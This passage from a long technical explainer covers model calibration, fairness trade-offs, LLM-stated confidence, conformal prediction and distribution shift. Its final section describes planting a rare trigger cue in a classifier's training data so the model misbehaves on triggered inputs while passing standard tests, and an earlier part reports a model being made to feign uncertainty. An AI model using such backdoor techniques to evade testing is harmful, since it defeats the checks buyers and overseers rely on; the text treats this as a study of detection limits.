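where p is the raw probability and p′ the corrected one. Changing b moves all the predictions up or down, and changing a spreads them out or draws them together. In the example, setting a to about 1.13 and b to about −0.46 turns 10 percent into 5 and 60 into 50. The same curve would turn a prediction of 30 percent into about 20, although no patient had that prediction. If the true relationship has a different shape, the correction will be wrong there.

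Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw prediction should never receive a lower corrected one. It sorts the cases by prediction and pools neighbouring cases wherever the observed rate falls as the prediction rises. If four equal bands have observed rates of 4, 9, 7 and 20 percent, the corrected values are 4, 8, 8 and 20. This method can follow any rising shape, but it needs more data and can do more damage. Pooled cases all get the same corrected value, even if their raw predictions differed. If none of the lowest-scoring patients in the sample had the disease, the next such patient gets a risk of exactly zero and would not be treated at any threshold above zero.

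*Beyond ECE* (2026) checked whether boosted trees placed too much confidence in wrong answers on 15 data sets. The raw predictions had this problem on 6 data sets, compared with 3 after Platt scaling and 11 after isotonic regression. Ghawami's cancer networks followed the same pattern, with only about 360 cases for fitting the correction. Without the allowance for multiple tests, 14 of the 15 failed before correction, compared with 6 after Platt scaling and 12 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression can still be the better choice. It worked best for four of five models in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), which examined predictions of which telephone customers would leave.

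Some models are better without recalibration. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, the strongest methods, including EBMs and CatBoost, seldom gained from it, perhaps partly because setting cases aside for recalibration leaves fewer for training. Platt scaling improved log-loss, a measure related to the Brier score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, in only 49.8 percent of trials. Beta calibration, which uses a more flexible curve, helped in 67.1 percent.

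Platt scaling keeps the order of the cases as long as a is positive, so it can't fix a bad ranking. Likewise, Rabanser (2025) argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that when a model gives no answer at low confidence, calibration alone won't fix a confidence score that puts cases in the wrong order. Corrections also go out of date as patients and treatments change. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that the maintainers of one established family of scores re-estimate it periodically.

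### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Even after a repair, predictions may be right only on average over broad ranges. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) works out how a cautious person should act on such predictions. Full calibration means that, among all cases with the same forecast, outcomes occur at the predicted rates. This is a reasonable aim for a single probability, but it is far harder for a forecast that divides 100 percent among ten diagnoses, because the data needed grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

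A weaker condition, *decision calibration*, is enough for many purposes. It requires the average forecast to match the average outcome among all cases where the forecast would lead to the same action. If patients are treated when their predicted risk is above 10 percent, this means one check on the patients above that threshold and one on those below. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for someone who knows only that the forecasts pass these checks, no strategy has a better worst-case result than acting as if every forecast were correct.

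Suppose 100 patients with a predicted risk of 2 percent really have a risk of 12 percent, while 400 with a predicted risk of 9 percent really have a risk of 6.5 percent. The average prediction and the average risk are both 7.6 percent, so the predictions pass the check, but the first 100 patients don't get the treatment they should. The theorem is worded for the worst case and covers only someone who has no way of discovering this, so a hospital that does discover it should act on what it has found.

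If the probabilities are right only on average within bands, the cautious rule is to act on the band's average. For example, if patients with predicted risks between 5 and 15 percent have an average risk of 9 percent, and the treatment threshold is 10 percent, nobody in that band gets treatment, including a patient with a predicted risk of 14 percent.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a related cautious rule on forecasts of bicycle rentals and house prices. For bicycles, its average payoff on ordinary test data was 0.463, against 0.474 for trusting the forecast. When the researchers changed the outcomes to hurt the trusting policy as much as the calibration guarantee allowed, the average payoff was 0.412 with the cautious rule and 0.393 with trust. Caution therefore lowered the payoff by 0.011 in the first case and raised it by 0.019 in the second, both small differences, and its protection applies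 only while the calibration guarantee holds.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group it covers. Suppose it predicts a 10 percent risk of illness for each of 500 men and 500 women, and 5 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women fall ill. The overall rate is 10 percent, as predicted. But if doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is at least 12 percent, they will treat nobody, though they should treat the women.

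Calibration within groups requires predictions to match outcomes in each group. Checking by sex and then by age could still miss an error that affects only older women. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires approximate calibration in every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. A program looks for a group and a band of predictions where the average outcome differs noticeably from the average prediction, shifts those predictions, and searches again. Each shift lowers the Brier score on the data by at least a fixed amount, so the search has to end.

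Someone still has to specify which groups to include, and small groups are hard to check. Among 40 patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent, the expected number of cases is 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. Two or six cases would not be unusual, so 40 patients are too few to distinguish a true risk of 5 percent from one of 15 percent.

### Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

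When groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, a score generally can't both mean the same thing in every group and make mistakes equally often in each. People often expect a fair score to do both. In this invented example, a "low" score means a 20 percent chance of rearrest in both groups, and a "high" score means a 60 percent chance.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
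|---|---|---|
| Low score | 75 people, 15 rearrested | 50 people, 10 rearrested |
| High score | 25 people, 15 rearrested | 50 people, 30 rearrested |
| Base rate | 30% | 40% |
| High score among those with no new arrest | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Low score among those rearrested | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to have had a high score in group B as in group A. A court could lower group B's false positive rate to 14 percent by randomly moving about 29 of its 50 high scorers to "low". A low score would then mean a 35 percent risk in group B and a 20 percent risk in group A, and more than two thirds of the people in group B who go on to be rearrested would have low scores.

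Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the connection in one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, FPR is the false positive rate (the share of people with no new arrest who got high scores) and FNR is the false negative rate (the share of people with a new arrest who got low scores). If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

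Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without a threshold. They asked for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance: people with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people without it. A short calculation shows why this rarely works. Call those averages x and y. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate b, so

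b = bx + (1 − b)y, which gives b / (1 − b) = y / (1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0, so the fraction on the right is undefined. The theorem applies to human judges as well as to software.

These results came from a dispute over the COMPAS bail score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores with two years of arrests in Broward County. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scored medium or high. Among those with a new arrest, 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had scored low. Northpointe (now equivant) replied that a higher score meant a similar chance of a new arrest for both groups. ProPublica's tables support this, since 63 percent of black defendants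 and 59 percent of white defendants who scored medium or high had a new arrest. Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, roughly equal predictive values made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

ProPublica's COMPAS data contained a mistake, but correcting it doesn't settle the argument. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data included too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. People with higher scores were therefore rearrested less often than the published figures suggest, but the correction hardly changes the error rates.

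Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right but wanted different things from the score. A judge needs calibration within groups, because otherwise the same score means different risks for defendants in different groups, but calibration doesn't make the consequences fair. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a high score brings a longer penalty. If the penalty were ten weeks longer, ProPublica's error rates imply that black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two weeks more on average than white defendants with none. A court can shrink that gap without changing the score by reducing the extra penalty. A more informative score may also narrow the gap, so the theorem doesn't justify every gap. And if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests will reproduce that difference.

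In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness, some of which are incompatible with each other. Legislators and courts should choose among them, but a vendor who reports only one kind has already made part of that choice.

### Confidence stated by large language models

A large language model can give a probability along with its answer, and users may trust the answer because of that number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25 percent confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5 percent of the questions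 correctly and Gemini 82.7 percent, so similar Brier scores can come from quite different mixtures of accuracy and calibration.

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues report an extreme case on very hard tasks. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, state a probability for each, and then try to solve them. After they removed flawed or already solved problems, 87 remained.

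| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems. It solved 9, which is impressive for open problems but far fewer than predicted. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 percent would score. Selection probably made this worse, because a list of the problems a model rates highest will include many that it overrated. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or higher and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time could reasonably start with the highest-rated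 problems.

Platt scaling can correct much of this kind of error if enough outcomes are known. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it lowered the Brier scores of four models not specially trained for the task by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three trained models by at most 0.007. Each correction needed labelled cases from the same field. A hospital can collect those from its own records, but nine successes in one branch of geometry are little evidence for correcting a model's confidence there, and even less for correcting it in another branch.

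## Attaching a guaranteed error rate with conformal prediction

Corrected probabilities are still estimates, and neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression limits how wrong they can be on new cases. A statistical guarantee does, as long as its assumptions hold. The simplest such guarantee applies to a model that made no mistakes in testing.

Suppose a model gets 3,000 independent cases right. If its true error rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of such a clean run would be

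(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05,

and a higher error rate would make it smaller still. A tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. For any number of cases n above 30, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After 60 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only a complication rate above 5 percent.

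A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. The cases must also be independent and typical of future ones. Three thousand scans of 300 patients carry less information than 3,000 scans of different patients. A kind of failure that never came up in testing may still occur.

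Most useful models make mistakes. If a model misdiagnoses one patient in five, a bound on its error rate only confirms that it is wrong about that often. With conformal prediction, the user instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and the program lists as many possible answers as needed to stay within that rate.

### From scores to prediction sets

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. One of them was Vapnik, whose bound for support vector machines Breiman had cited. The most common version is *split conformal prediction*, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out in four steps:

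1. Train a model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Take some calibration cases, which played no part in training and whose true answers are known. Give each a score that is high when the model did badly on it, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. For an error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
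4. For a new case, work out the score that each possible answer would get if it were true. Include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90 percent coverage, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 15 percent. The table applies this rule to two invented patients who are short of breath.

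| Possible diagnosis | Model's probability, patient A | Model's probability, patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90% | 40% |
| Heart failure | 6% | 33% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 3% | 19% |
| Asthma | 1% | 8% |
| Prediction set | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, heart failure, clot |

When the answer is a number, the score can be the size of the model's error. If the 90th smallest error in predicting a drop in blood pressure is 6 mmHg, the program reports its prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg for every patient. This interval is wider than necessary for patients whose response is easy to predict, and too narrow for those whose response is hard to predict. A refinement trains the model to predict a low and a high value for each patient, then widens or narrows all the intervals by the same amount until enough of the calibration cases fall inside.

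### Why the guarantee holds for any model

The proof needs only a ranking argument. Put the new patient's score for the true diagnosis together with the 99 calibration scores. If old and new cases are exchangeable, nothing marks out the new patient in advance, so that patient's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking. The prediction set contains the true diagnosis whenever the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when it holds one of the first 90 places. The probability is

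90 / 100 = 90%.

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Coverage is at least 1 − α, and without ties it exceeds that by at most 1/(n + 1). The formula uses n + 1 because the new case also takes a place in the ranking. A 95 percent target needs at least 19 calibration cases. With only 10, the cut-off would be the 11th smallest of 10 scores, which doesn't exist, so the program has to include every answer.

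*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage depends on the exchangeability of the scores and not on the correctness of the model. The proof also assumes nothing about how the model works, so a hospital could attach the same 90 percent guarantee to a short rule list, to eCART or to a neural network that nobody can follow. This is the strongest argument that a user can rely on an opaque model without inspecting it.

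A bad model needs large sets to reach the coverage target. If its scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of about 90 percent of the possible answers, or nine out of ten diagnoses. Such sets would meet the target but be useless. Coverage therefore can't help a buyer choose between two models, because both will reach the target. The buyer should compare how large their sets are and how often they contain a single answer.

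For a yes-or-no outcome, the only possible sets are "yes", "no", both and neither. If the outcome is rare, the guarantee is easy to satisfy. In the Michigan data that Kamran and colleagues used, 4.9 percent of hospital stays involved sepsis, so a program that answered "no sepsis" for every patient would have about 95 percent coverage and would never warn anyone. Computing a separate cut-off for each true answer fixes this, using only sepsis cases for "sepsis" and only other cases for "no sepsis". The set then contains the truth for at least 90 percent of patients with sepsis and at least 90 percent of those without. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will produce the set "both" for most patients, so users can easily see its weakness.

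### How far one calibration sample can mislead

The 90 percent is an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. The hospital draws only one, and an unlucky sample gives a cut-off that is too low for every later patient. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the spread. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, the true coverage with 99 calibration cases has a standard deviation of

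√(0.1 × 0.9 / 101) ≈ 0.03.

About 19 samples in 20 will therefore give a true coverage between 84 and 96 percent. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, the range is roughly 88 to 92 percent. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, warn that someone who asks for 90 percent coverage with few cases may get closer to 85 percent.

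*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean coverage. A hospital that wants assurance about its own sample can use a stricter cut-off. With 99 cases, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives more than 95 percent confidence that true coverage is at least 90 percent, but it makes the sets larger. If the hospital takes the largest score, the sets miss none of the 99 calibration cases, so by the surgeons' rule it can be 95 percent confident that they will miss fewer than about 3 percent of future ones.

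Another way to reduce the spread is to stop dividing the data. *Full conformal prediction* uses every case for both training and calibration, but it has to refit the model for each possible label of each new case. For photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, that means 1,000 refits per photograph. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu first run a faster conformal method that discards unlikely labels, then refit the model only for the rest. The error rates of the two stages add up, so a user who wants an overall error rate of 10 percent might allow 0.5 percent for the first stage and 9.5 percent for the second. With a classifier that is quick to update, the extra time is about 30 milliseconds per photograph.

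### Average coverage and coverage for each patient

A 90 percent guarantee can also hide large differences between patients. If the sets contain the truth for 95 percent of one group, which makes up nine tenths of the patients, and for 45 percent of everyone else, overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The hospital's statements about the average are all true, but for patients in the smaller group the set is wrong more often than right. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a more extreme example, in which a doctor's intervals are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25. They observe that a patient who gets a bad prediction is not comforted by knowing that someone else's very accurate one makes up for it.

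Patients would prefer a guarantee for people with the same age, history and test results as them. Earlier work by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman showed that no method can usefully provide this without further assumptions. When the inputs include finely measured quantities, no past patient matches the new one exactly. Unless similar patients can be assumed to have similar outcomes, past records give no information about the new patient's combination of inputs. A method that guaranteed 95 percent coverage for that combination, however outcomes actually depend on the inputs, would have to allow for any outcome, so its intervals would be infinitely wide on average. The result doesn't apply where the inputs take only a few values, each shared by many past patients. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating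 each individual's average or median outcome.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage for every possible subgroup containing at least 10 percent of patients. A crude way to meet it is to give everyone 99.5 percent intervals. If these miss at most 5 patients in 1,000, then even if all 5 belong to the same subgroup of 100, that subgroup still has 95 percent coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the data. If errors follow a bell curve, 99.5 percent intervals are about 43 percent wider than 95 percent intervals, which some users could accept. The increase is much larger when extreme errors are more frequent, and covering smaller subgroups would require even wider intervals.

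These theorems cover every possible subgroup, including groups of patients with nothing in common. A hospital can do much better for groups it names in advance. It runs the same procedure separately on each group's calibration cases, which gives each group its own cut-off and 90 percent guarantee. In the example above, the sets for the neglected tenth would grow until they contained the truth 90 percent of the time. The other patients' sets might shrink, because their coverage had been above 90 percent.

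Each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own. With 50 cases, the standard deviation of a group's coverage is about 4 percentage points. Somebody also has to choose which groups to protect, as with calibration within groups. Some methods allow overlapping groups, but Barber and colleagues show that intervals have to widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

Other methods aim for individual coverage without guaranteeing it. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) builds intervals from two estimates of uncertainty. One reflects how much outcomes vary among similar patients, and the other how little data the model had on patients like this one. The method learns from the data how to weight them, so intervals can widen for unusual patients. On 17 data sets, its intervals were on average 28.3 and 17.5 percent narrower than those based on either estimate alone, with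 about the same overall coverage. Coverage for each individual is guaranteed only with unlimited data and models that converge to the truth.

### Abstaining, and limiting other kinds of error

A program can give one answer when it is confident and otherwise pass the case to a person, instead of listing several answers. Choosing the confidence threshold directly from the error rate on the calibration cases would be too optimistic, because a low rate may be partly luck. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a safer procedure, which starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it until just before the upper confidence limit for the error rate among the cases the program would answer passes the target.

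The figures below are invented for an example with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of at most 10 percent wrong answers. The last column is a 95 percent upper limit.

| Answer only if confidence is at least | Cases answered | Wrong | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 450 | 36 | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The hospital should choose the 90 percent threshold of these three, because it can then be 95 percent confident that no more than a tenth of the program's future answers will be wrong. At 80 percent, the observed error rate is below the target, but the true rate may not be.

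The guarantee covers only the cases the model answers. In this example, staff still have to handle the other 700, which are probably the hardest. A model's owner can also abuse abstention. Rabanser shows that someone can make a model report false uncertainty about chosen cases while its accuracy stays high. A lender could use this to avoid serving certain applicants without formally refusing them. Rabanser's defence is to check the model's stated confidence against outcomes and to prove cryptographically that the lender is running the model that passed the check. A simpler precaution is to ask for abstention rates by group.

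Missing the truth is not always the right error to count. A program that outlines a tumour on an image almost never gets every point right, so a surgeon would rather know how much of the tumour it leaves out. *Conformal risk control* limits the average of any bounded loss that can only fall as the set grows. Here the loss is the fraction of the tumour missed, and marking more of the image can only reduce it. To keep the average below 10 percent, the program lowers its threshold for marking a point until the average loss on n calibration images is at most

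0.1 − (1 − 0.1) / n,

which is 9.91 percent for 1,000 images. The small reduction allows for the new image, whose loss could be as high as 100 percent.

This is still an average, so a program that outlined nine tumours perfectly and missed the tenth altogether would meet the target. The theorem also limits only the chosen type of error. In another example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a program for finding abusive online comments could flag at most 10 percent of harmless ones, and it caught 70 percent of the abusive ones. The theorem guarantees the 10 percent limit, but the 70 percent is an ordinary test result and could fall if people started wording their insults differently.

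### Two studies of coverage after a shift

All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how badly coverage can fail when they don't. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, with 60 set aside for calibration and 61 for testing. All five ranked the test patients perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Their prediction sets had a coverage target of 90 percent and covered 80 to 98 percent of the test patients, depending on the model.

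Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital. The AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about what guessing would achieve, and coverage fell to between 21 and 25 percent. The sets from four of the models gave little sign of trouble, since at least 80 percent of the patients still got a single answer. Logistic regression gave every patient a single answer and was right for 23.7 percent, exactly the share who had kidney disease, so it had probably classified everyone as ill. The fifth model, XGBoost, would at least have alerted a doctor, because it left the set empty for more than half the patients, meaning that neither answer resembled the calibration cases closely enough.

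This was a small and deliberately harsh test. The Boston records are a public sample meant for trying out software. Only 23 of the patients had kidney disease, or 24 percent, compared with 62.5 percent of the Indian patients. The records also lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled these in with typical values from the Indian patients. The results don't show how much each difference contributed to the failure, and Eniolade doesn't present them as an estimate of performance in real care. They show that a guarantee can fail completely while the program keeps producing single answers.

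Logistic regression reached only 80 percent coverage even in India. This is more likely due to chance than to the model's poor probabilities, the cause Eniolade gives. The guarantee holds however poor the probabilities are, because bad ones lead to larger sets. With 60 calibration and 61 test patients, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so it is not remarkable for one model in five to fall 10 points short.

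Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied much larger data sets, from business rather than medicine. The models filled in eight fields on a company's sales orders, such as payment terms and shipping conditions. They were trained on orders placed before February 2020. Lee calibrated them on part of the orders from February to July 2020, then measured coverage on the rest of those orders and on later ones, placed after the pandemic had disrupted trade. The target coverage was again 90 percent. Each figure is an average over 50 training runs, and the last column is explained below.

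| Field | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Share of importance in top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
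| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

The calibration sets contained at least 35,000 orders each, so sampling chance can't explain the drops in coverage. When Lee repeated the exercise using only data from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell far less. Yet the same disruption ruined three of the guarantees and left another unaffected. Three standard methods of detecting distribution shift detected a shift in all eight fields, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the size of the drop. An organisation that relied on them would have known that its orders had changed, but not which models to stop using.

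Lee proposes measuring how heavily a model depends on its most important input, which a post hoc method called SHAP can estimate before anyone uses the model. All three failures in the table come from models with more than 40 percent of the importance on one input. Two of the models that did better also exceed this threshold, which Lee chose after seeing these eight tasks. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the rank correlation between the top input's share of importance and the loss of coverage was 0.85. The measure worked for boosted trees, but much less well for random forests and neural networks.

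In two of the three failures, the most important input was the sales document number. Hardly any document numbers from before the pandemic appeared again later, so this input was of little use for predicting new orders. Anyone who read a list of the main inputs could have questioned it, but the problem was not visible in the coverage figures from early 2020. The conformal guarantee removes the need to inspect a model only as long as the cases stay the same.

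### Restoring coverage when cases change

Each method for dealing with shift replaces exchangeability with a different assumption. *Weighted conformal prediction* assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, so that patients with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome as before. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a program that predicts diseases from MRI scans. It was calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but is used at a hospital where only 5 percent of patients are infants. Each infant's score therefore gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the program finds the cut-off from the weighted scores. If the weights are right, the full guarantee holds again. The cut-off is less stable, though, because 200 scans weighted this way provide only about as much information as 110 equally weighted ones.

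The assumption would not help with the kidney models, because seven inputs were missing. A Boston patient and an Indian patient with the same values for the remaining inputs could have had quite different kidneys. Weighting can't fully solve the selective labels problem in lending either. Loan officers may have relied on facts outside the files, and the bank has no similar cases to weight for applicants it would never approve.

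If conditions drift gradually, a program can give more weight to recent cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a theorem that limits the damage. Coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of the total weight on past case i and εᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how different the conditions behind that case were from today's. If every εᵢ is 0.05, a 90 percent target guarantees at least 80 percent. But nobody knows the εᵢ, so in practice the formula is a reason to favour recent data more than a number to rely on. In a test on temperature forecasts, a window of recent cases recovered quickly after an abrupt change in the data, with no formal guarantee.

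*Adaptive conformal inference* makes no assumption about how conditions change. It enlarges its prediction sets after each miss and shrinks them slightly after each success, so that coverage over a long run comes close to the target. It needs prompt feedback on outcomes, so it suits a weather service better than a bank, and coverage may be poor for a while after a sudden change. On Lee's three worst tasks it raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points, but the sets for sales group then contained between 74 and 89 percent of the 459 possible answers. They were this large because the method could restore the error rate but not the information the model had lost. Retraining every quarter recovered about 19 points for shipping condition and only 2 for sales group, in a single run of each.

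The most dependable remedy is to calibrate on a fresh sample of cases with known outcomes from the place where people will use the model. This restores average coverage whatever the shift was, provided that later cases resemble the sample. If Eniolade had set the cut-offs with Boston patients, the sets would have contained the true answer about 90 percent of the time. Most of them would probably have contained both answers, and a doctor would have seen at once that the models were useless there.

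In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of a small fresh sample. They use part of it to train a second model, the audit model, which predicts whether the old model will be right about a given case. If the old model labels a case as fraud and the audit model estimates a 70 percent chance that the label is right, the corrected probability of fraud is 70 percent. They use the rest of the sample to set the cut-off. The guarantee still applies only on average across cases, but in their tests coverage improved substantially on the cases where the old model was weak. A second version groups cases by the audit model's confidence and guarantees coverage within each group. Both versions assume that the change is over by the time the sample is collected, an assumption that fraud can violate because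 fraudsters keep changing their methods.

A fresh sample can be large enough for the guarantee to hold but too small to make the predictions useful. In the earlier example, the bank lends to a random 15 of the applicants it would normally refuse. For a 90 percent target, the cut-off is the 15th smallest of the 15 scores, which is the score of the worst prediction. The guarantee would then be valid for other applicants the bank would normally refuse, but most of their prediction sets would probably contain both "repays" and "defaults".

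## What tests of a model's outputs cannot show

Validation, calibration and conformal prediction all compare a model's outputs with known outcomes. Two models can give identical outputs on every test case, so that these methods can't tell them apart, and still behave quite differently on a kind of case the test left out. This is the strongest argument for also looking inside the model.

### Two models that pass the same tests

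Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turn this argument into a theorem. A two-term score is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a lender refuses a loan whenever

s = 2x + wv

is above zero. Here x is how far the applicant's debts are above or below average, and v is 1 if the application came through a broker and 0 if it didn't. Model A has w = 0 and model B has w = 8. The lender tests both models before it starts working with brokers, so v is 0 in every test case.

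| Applicant | x | v | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test case, low debts | −1 | 0 | −2, approve | −2, approve |
| Test case, high debts | 1 | 0 | 2, refuse | 2, refuse |
| Later case, low debts, broker | −1 | 1 | −2, approve | 6, refuse |

Since 8 × 0 = 0, the two scores agree on every test case. Accuracy, AUROC, calibration and conformal coverage depend only on the inputs, outputs and outcomes in the test, so they are also the same for both scores, however many cases the lender collects. A statistical check that flags B 5 percent of the time will also flag A 5 percent of the time.

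Once the brokers start sending applications, B refuses everyone they send whose x is above −4, which is nearly everyone. Suppose both models were 90 percent accurate, half of all applicants would repay, and 60 percent of applications now come through brokers. If brokers' customers are no different from the others, A remains 90 percent accurate and B falls to

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

By the theorem, such pairs exist for any loss of accuracy below 50 percentage points. When Shakhovska and colleagues let the extra input vary slightly in the test instead of fixing it at zero, coverage for the two models still differed by less than half a percentage point.

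### How much the theorem proves

Shakhovska and colleagues built their pair of models to prove that the problem can exist, and they don't claim that models in use are typically like this. If v had also been 0 throughout the training data, a lender would have had no reason to give it a weight of 8, and many fitting programs would have set the weight to zero. A large weight is more likely when the training data differ from the test data, for instance because someone has tampered with the training data.

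Shakhovska and colleagues tried this with a model that predicted which messages from war-reporting Telegram channels would be widely forwarded. They planted a rare cue in up to 80 percent of the widely forwarded training messages, then added the same cue to other messages after testing. The share of those messages that the model wrongly classed as widely forwarded rose from 24 to 89 percent. Coverage on clean test messages fell only from 90 to 89 percent.

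The lender could have caught model B by submitting the same applicant twice, once with v at 0 and once with v at 1. The scores would differ by 8, which is the hidden weight. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only tests on cases drawn from the original source. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under those conditions, nobody can certify a closed commercial model against this kind of failure before it is used. A buyer who can choose which cases to submit isn't limited in this way, but has to know what to try. A broker field is easy to spot on a list of inputs, but a trigger phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of a trillion sequences.

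The inspection that Shakhovska and colleagues propose has its own weakness, because it needs a reference. It measures how strongly a model responds to each input and compares the resulting profile with that of a model assumed to be sound. In the lending example, A's profile is (2, 0) and B's is (2, 8). Their similarity is

(2 × 2 + 0 × 8) / (2 × √(2² + 8²)) ≈ 0.24,

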